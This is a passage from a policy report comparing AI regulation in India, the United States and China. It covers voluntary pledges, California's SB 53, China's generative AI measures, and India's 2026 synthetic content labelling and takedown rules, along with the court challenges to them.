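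In return, the government could offer access to regulatory sandboxes, official certification, technical help and investment. A sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. These rewards would help a start-up that needs money or credibility much more than a large foreign developer that has plenty of both.

India already has a model for self-certification. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. A developer assesses the risk of bias, sets thresholds for acceptable results and tests the system against them. The developer can certify the result itself or use an independent auditor. The maker of a hiring tool could use this process to find out whether the tool penalises career gaps, but it is not required to do so or to publish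 a bad result.

The Guidelines' action plan has no calendar dates, only broad phases such as short and medium term. The committee put an India-specific risk framework, based on evidence of actual harm, among the short-term tasks. But it left the incident reporting systems, which would supply much of that evidence, to the medium term, along with sandboxes and amendments to existing laws. Officials would therefore have to classify risks before they had much incident data, and might amend laws just as the first reports came in.

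The committee also proposed a circular listing the laws that apply to AI. It would be cheap to produce and would most help small firms, which are the least able to pay lawyers to find the relevant rules.

The voluntary approach did produce some company pledges. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading foreign developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. This addresses a gap, because a safety test in English may miss failures in Tamil or Marathi. But the pledges focus more on AI's usefulness and economic effects than on its dangers, and they don't require the kind of outside audits promised in the Accord.

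### A new frontier model in three places

Suppose a large US company that has signed the Accord and the New Delhi commitments is about to release a frontier model in California and India. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations.

| | What the company must do | What it has promised or been asked to do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Obey existing law, including any export controls on the model | Let the government examine the model before release; set up the Accord's safety team, audit and internal controls |
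| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on the model; report serious safety incidents | Anything in its safety framework, which the law then requires it to follow |
| New Delhi | Obey the IT Act, data protection law as it comes into force, and the labelling rules where they apply | Publish a transparency report for India; handle complaints; share usage data and improve multilingual testing |

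California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

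SB 53 doesn't require a permit and leaves most of the framework's content to the company, but it makes the company's promises legally binding. If a company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model for cyberattack skills, it breaks the law by skipping the test. Companies can respond by promising less, so this method works best with some minimum requirements. The law also doesn't cover developers that reach the same abilities with less computing power than its threshold.

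India could adopt this approach without writing a detailed legal code for AI. A short law could require large developers to publish a safety plan for India and follow it. This would make the Guidelines' transparency reports enforceable while leaving companies free to choose their technical methods.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a stricter proposal before Congress. The July 2026 bill would have a new Commerce Department official receive incident reports and license the organisations that check frontier developers. Under the Accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

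### Sector regulators and state laws

Both countries leave much of the oversight of AI's everyday use to industry regulators. India's most developed example is in finance. The Reserve Bank of India's August 2025 report on AI, known as FREE-AI, supplied the seven principles in the Guidelines and made 26 recommendations. It recommends that each bank's board approve an AI policy and that banks keep a list of their AI systems, audit them and report incidents. It also recommends leniency for a first mistake if the bank had proper safeguards. The report, written by a committee, does not bind banks, but the Reserve Bank can turn its advice into binding directions.

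India's securities regulator made a binding rule in 2025 that holds the firms it supervises responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from others. In 2023, the telecom regulator recommended a new statutory AI authority, with binding duties for high-risk uses that affect people directly. In October 2026, it published guidelines for its own sector, which are still in draft. India's sector approach therefore includes some binding rules, but a person's protection depends on which regulator is involved.

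The United States has similar gaps, though some of its older laws give people more rights. If a US lender rejects a loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons, even when an algorithm made the decision. But such rights depend on an active regulator to enforce them. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that Trump's removal of members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, raised concerns about enforcement.

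US states have regulated some of what Congress has not. Takshashila counted more than 70 AI-related laws in at least 27 states in 2025. New York and California have regulated frontier models, and Colorado has passed a law against algorithmic discrimination. The federal government has resisted state regulation. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against the Colorado law, and members of both parties drafted a bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. An earlier attempt in Congress to block new state AI rules for ten years failed.

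Indian states have less room than US states to regulate AI. The US Constitution leaves to the states the powers it does not give to the federal government, while India's gives unlisted subjects to Parliament, which also controls communications. Indian states run the police and public health services, so they could regulate some of their own uses of AI. So far they have worked mostly through policies, such as Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy on safe and ethical AI. India thus avoids a patchwork of conflicting state laws, but it has no state legislature that can, like California's, act when the national one does not and give others results to study.

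### Different aims behind "pro-innovation"

People often describe both India and the United States as "pro-innovation", and Takshashila's comparison gives this some support. Its researchers scored the United States, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitics, social wellbeing and the state's capacity to govern. They concluded that in 2025 every major power "chose innovation over accountability".

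The researchers acknowledge that the scores are somewhat subjective. The categories are also broad. "Promotion of innovation" covers infrastructure funding, limits on market entry, training and research strength, so two countries with very different policies could earn the same score. The report covers 2025, before the export controls on Anthropic, the Accord and India's labelling rules.

The two governments also have different goals for innovation. US policy aims to keep American companies ahead and to have other countries build on American chips, models and standards. India wants its people and businesses to use AI widely and to rely less on foreign suppliers. Takshashila points to India's work on multilingual models and on tools that help an overstretched state deliver public services. Light regulation in the US protects companies that already lead the world, while in India it is meant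 to help an industry grow but also benefits its foreign competitors.

Their power over those firms is just as unequal. India can block a service within its borders, as it did with TikTok in 2020, but this mainly hurts its own users if they need the service. When Washington acted against Fable 5, customers in India lost the model along with everyone else, and no Indian regulator had a say. India's support for domestic models is partly a response to this risk but does not remove it, because those models still depend heavily on chips designed in the United States, whose export Washington also controls.

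## India's content rules and China's generative AI rules

In China, a company must assess a chatbot's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before opening it to the public. India has no such requirement, but it has strict rules on what people post online, and since February 2026 these have covered realistic AI-made images, audio and video. This is why India is seen as regulating AI lightly despite its strict content rules.

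### China's Interim Measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A bank can build an assistant for its own staff without following them, but it must follow them once it opens the assistant to customers.

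Under China's generative AI measures, providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is "fake and harmful". They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Providers are responsible for content as its producers, whereas Indian law leaves open whether this is true of chatbot providers. Legal and media scholars Zou and Zhang identify the safety of information content as a particular focus of the measures.

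Training data must come from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. Using personal information requires consent or another legal basis. Developers must also work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse, and regulators can ask where it came from and how people labelled it.

The security assessment and filing apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in guidance issued in February 2024. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

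The measures call this step a filing, but it works as an approval because a company cannot lawfully launch without the CAC's acceptance. The CAC's list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Companies that build an app on a listed model complete a simpler local registration.

China added detailed labelling rules on 1 September 2025. AI-made content that could confuse the public needs a visible or audible label, and lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Files must also carry hidden metadata that identifies the provider and the item. Social platforms must check uploads for this metadata. If it is missing but they detect signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. Users can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record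 for at least six months.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethics rules and risk monitoring, but it places few direct duties on companies.

### The March 2024 advisory

India briefly tried to require permission too. On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an unreliable or insufficiently tested AI model. They also had to warn users that the model's answers might be wrong and report back within 15 days. The advisory followed a public row over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

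Start-ups and investors objected. A junior minister said the permission requirement was aimed at large platforms, and on 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the request to label unreliable models.

The advisory had little legal force. The IT Act gives MeitY no express power to license AI models, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* notes that advisories have no legal authority of their own. However, MeitY presented this one as part of the care that platforms must already take to keep safe harbour, their protection from liability for users' posts. A company that ignored it risked having to defend that choice in court.

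Other requests in MeitY's advisories, for labels, unique identifiers and automated tools, became binding in February 2026, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

### India's rules on synthetic content

MeitY issued the new rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. They impose India's first binding duties specific to AI by amending the IT Rules of 2021, which set conditions for safe harbour.

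They apply to "synthetically generated information". As Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* sets out, content must meet three conditions to fall within this definition:

- It is audio, visual or audio-visual, and someone used a computer to create or alter it.
- It appears real, authentic or true.
- It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for a real one.

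The rules cover cloned voices and fake news clips, but not text or obvious cartoons. They also exclude good-faith work on documents and teaching materials, routine edits such as colour correction, and accessibility aids such as subtitles.

Services that let people make or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful material. This includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents, material on obtaining explosives or weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it. The service must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

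According to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, social networks with more than five million users must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic posts before publishing them.

MeitY's draft of October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final rules do not include this requirement, although LawSikho, a legal education company, reports that they do. SCC Online (2026), in a close paraphrase of the notified rules, gives no minimum size, and Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm that commented on the draft, explains that the ministry dropped the figure. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that a flexible "prominent" standard replaced it.

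The rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints, whether or not AI made the content.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint from someone shown in a nude, sexual or impersonating image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
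| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Hindustan Times' *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026) dates the three-hour deadline to February 2026, although some newspapers presented it as new in August.

MeitY enforces these rules mainly through safe harbour. If a platform leaves a fake nude video online after the woman it depicts complains, the platform can lose its protection for that video, and she can then sue both the platform and the person who posted it. The threat is much weaker for a harmless unlabelled clip, because there may be no grounds for a lawsuit.

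A large platform loses protection if it "knowingly" allows unlabelled synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates argue that because the rules do not explain what counts as knowing, careful platforms may label too much, and users would then learn to ignore the labels.

### A chatbot that also makes video

Suppose a company launches a public chatbot that answers questions and makes short videos. The table shows its main duties in each country, assuming that India treats it as an intermediary.

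| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Pass a security assessment and file with the CAC; use lawful training data; set up a complaints channel | Get no approval; publish user rules, appoint a complaints officer, and build tools to block unlawful video and label the rest |
| A text answer | Keep out banned content, including political content; show that AI wrote it | Add no label, though general law still applies |
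| A realistic video | Add a visible label and hidden metadata | Block it if unlawful; otherwise add a prominent label and, where feasible, metadata |
| A cartoon | Usually add both labels | Add no label |
| After a complaint | Answer within the company's published time limit; if the content is illegal, stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities | Meet the deadlines above; suspend the user's account where appropriate; report certain crimes |

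Suppose a user now asks for a realistic video of a real politician conceding an election that has not taken place. The company must block the video in both countries, in India because it deceptively depicts a real person and in China because it is false information about politics.

If the filter fails, the user will probably post the video on a social network. In India, the network must remove it within two hours of the politician complaining of impersonation. The chatbot company can't delete a copy on someone else's service, but investigators can use the video's metadata to identify the tool that made it, unless someone has removed the metadata. China's measures also require the company to correct the model, for example by training it further. India's rules don't explicitly require retraining, though a filter that keeps failing would be hard to defend as a reasonable technical measure.

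In the EU, the company would have to put a machine-readable mark on its output so that software can detect it as AI-made (study for the European Commission, 2026).

The Indian column applies only if the chatbot is an intermediary, because the February rules bind only intermediaries. According to ANI (2026), in *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, the government told Parliament on 29 July that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. A company whose own model generates the video may not qualify as an intermediary.

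A company that is not an intermediary has no safe harbour to lose, so the labelling rules' main sanction doesn't affect it. It could still be directly liable for an unlawful video, but it might have no duty to label a lawful one. The rules' references to tools that create synthetic content suggest that MeitY meant to cover such companies. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects in its *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* that covering them stretches the idea of an intermediary too far. Parliament could remove the doubt by placing the labelling duty on anyone who offers such a tool.

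### Rule-making by one ministry

Pattanaik's objection to rule-making by one ministry applies only partly to formal rules, because the ministry has to lay them before both houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them. The rules still take effect without waiting for a vote. Advisories do not go through this process.

After public consultation on its draft of the February rules, MeitY dropped the 10% label and exempted text. SFLC.in and Nishith Desai Associates both approve of the exemption for text. But the Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, complained that the final rules contained sweeping bans missing from the draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*. The public had no chance to comment on those bans.

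A second set of draft amendments, published on 30 March 2026, would require platforms to obey the ministry's advisories, clarifications and guidelines to keep safe harbour. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and human rights groups, argues that this would make an administrative preference as binding as a lawful order. If such a rule had existed in March 2024, the demand for permission would probably have been binding for two weeks. The draft would also extend a code for news publishers to ordinary users who post about current affairs, and require platforms to keep user data for at least 180 days.

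In August an official said MeitY might bring in the rule on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

The government defends the February rules mainly on the need for speed. LawStreet, a legal news site, says the rules are meant to curb harms including irreversible damage to reputations, interference in elections and public disorder. A fake video released on the eve of an election can do its damage before a court hears the case, and a new statute can take years to pass. India published its first draft data protection bill in 2018 and did not pass the DPDP Act until 2023. According to ThePrint, the government also maintains that large platforms are technically able to act within three hours.

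This argument is strong for the two-hour rule on intimate images, because the victim can usually identify the content and every hour adds to the harm. It is weaker for the three-hour rule, which also covers defamation and contempt of court. Those cases often depend on context, and platforms have almost no time to contest an official's notice. SFLC.in warns that deadlines this short rule out human review and encourage platforms to remove lawful speech.

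The government has added some safeguards. Amended rules in force since 15 November 2025 require officials to give reasons in their takedown notices. Digital India, a government programme, says the rules make takedowns transparent, proportionate and accountable. In December 2026, MeitY also asked platforms to show these notices to affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). But that request came in an advisory, and it does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act.

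### Challenges in court

Court challenges to India's content rules have had few results so far. Comedian Kunal Kamra and lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged the Sahyog portal, which officials use to send takedown notices to platforms. On 11 September 2026 the Bombay High Court adjourned their petitions without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

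In a separate case in the Gujarat High Court, the petitioner wanted more regulation of deepfakes. The Supreme Court paused that case while the government sought to move it to the Supreme Court, according to Jain (2026), *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*.

Two newer petitions concern automated blocking. The February amendments require large social networks to use software that finds and removes exact copies of content already restricted under legal orders. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) reported on its own petition to restore two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings. On 19 November, the Delhi High Court agreed to seek responses.

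Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, filed the other petition. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) reports that the posts Meta made unavailable in India included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and photographs of party workers. Each named or showed Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, and Jain alleges that Meta was using Gandhi's name and picture as keywords. In its notices, Meta cited an automated system required by the IT Rules.

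The court has not ruled on the allegation. If it is true, Meta's software went well beyond what the rule requires, since a wedding invitation is unlikely to be an exact copy of banned content. Meta would be at fault for blocking too much, but the rule would still have given it a reason to do so, because the legal risk comes from missing a banned post.

### Where the likeness to China ends

India regulates AI lightly mainly before launch. A developer needs no permission to release a model, and the February rules do not regulate training data. The heavy duties begin when people make or share content, and most of them apply to platforms. But a company that offers a video generator must now design it to block some requests and label other results, so the content rules also regulate AI tools.

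Officials in both countries can get online content removed quickly, and companies in both have reason to remove too much. The systems differ in other ways:

- **Approval before release:** China requires it for most public chatbots. India asked for it once, for some models, and gave up after two weeks.
- **Political content:** China requires companies to uphold an official ideology. India does not, though it can order platforms to remove political posts on grounds such as public order.
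- **Courts:** Indian judges can strike down the government's rules, as the Bombay High Court did in 2024, when Kamra and others challenged a plan for an official unit to flag false news about the government. Chinese courts can review particular official decisions but cannot strike down national regulations as unconstitutional.
- **Elections:** Indian voters can replace the government that made the rules, while China holds no competitive national elections.

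Courts give limited protection to someone whose post is removed within three hours, because a ruling may take years. This matters most in an election campaign, when a wrongly blocked post can lose its value in a day. If the opposition won, it could repeal the rules, but it would also have the power to write new ones without a vote in Parliament.
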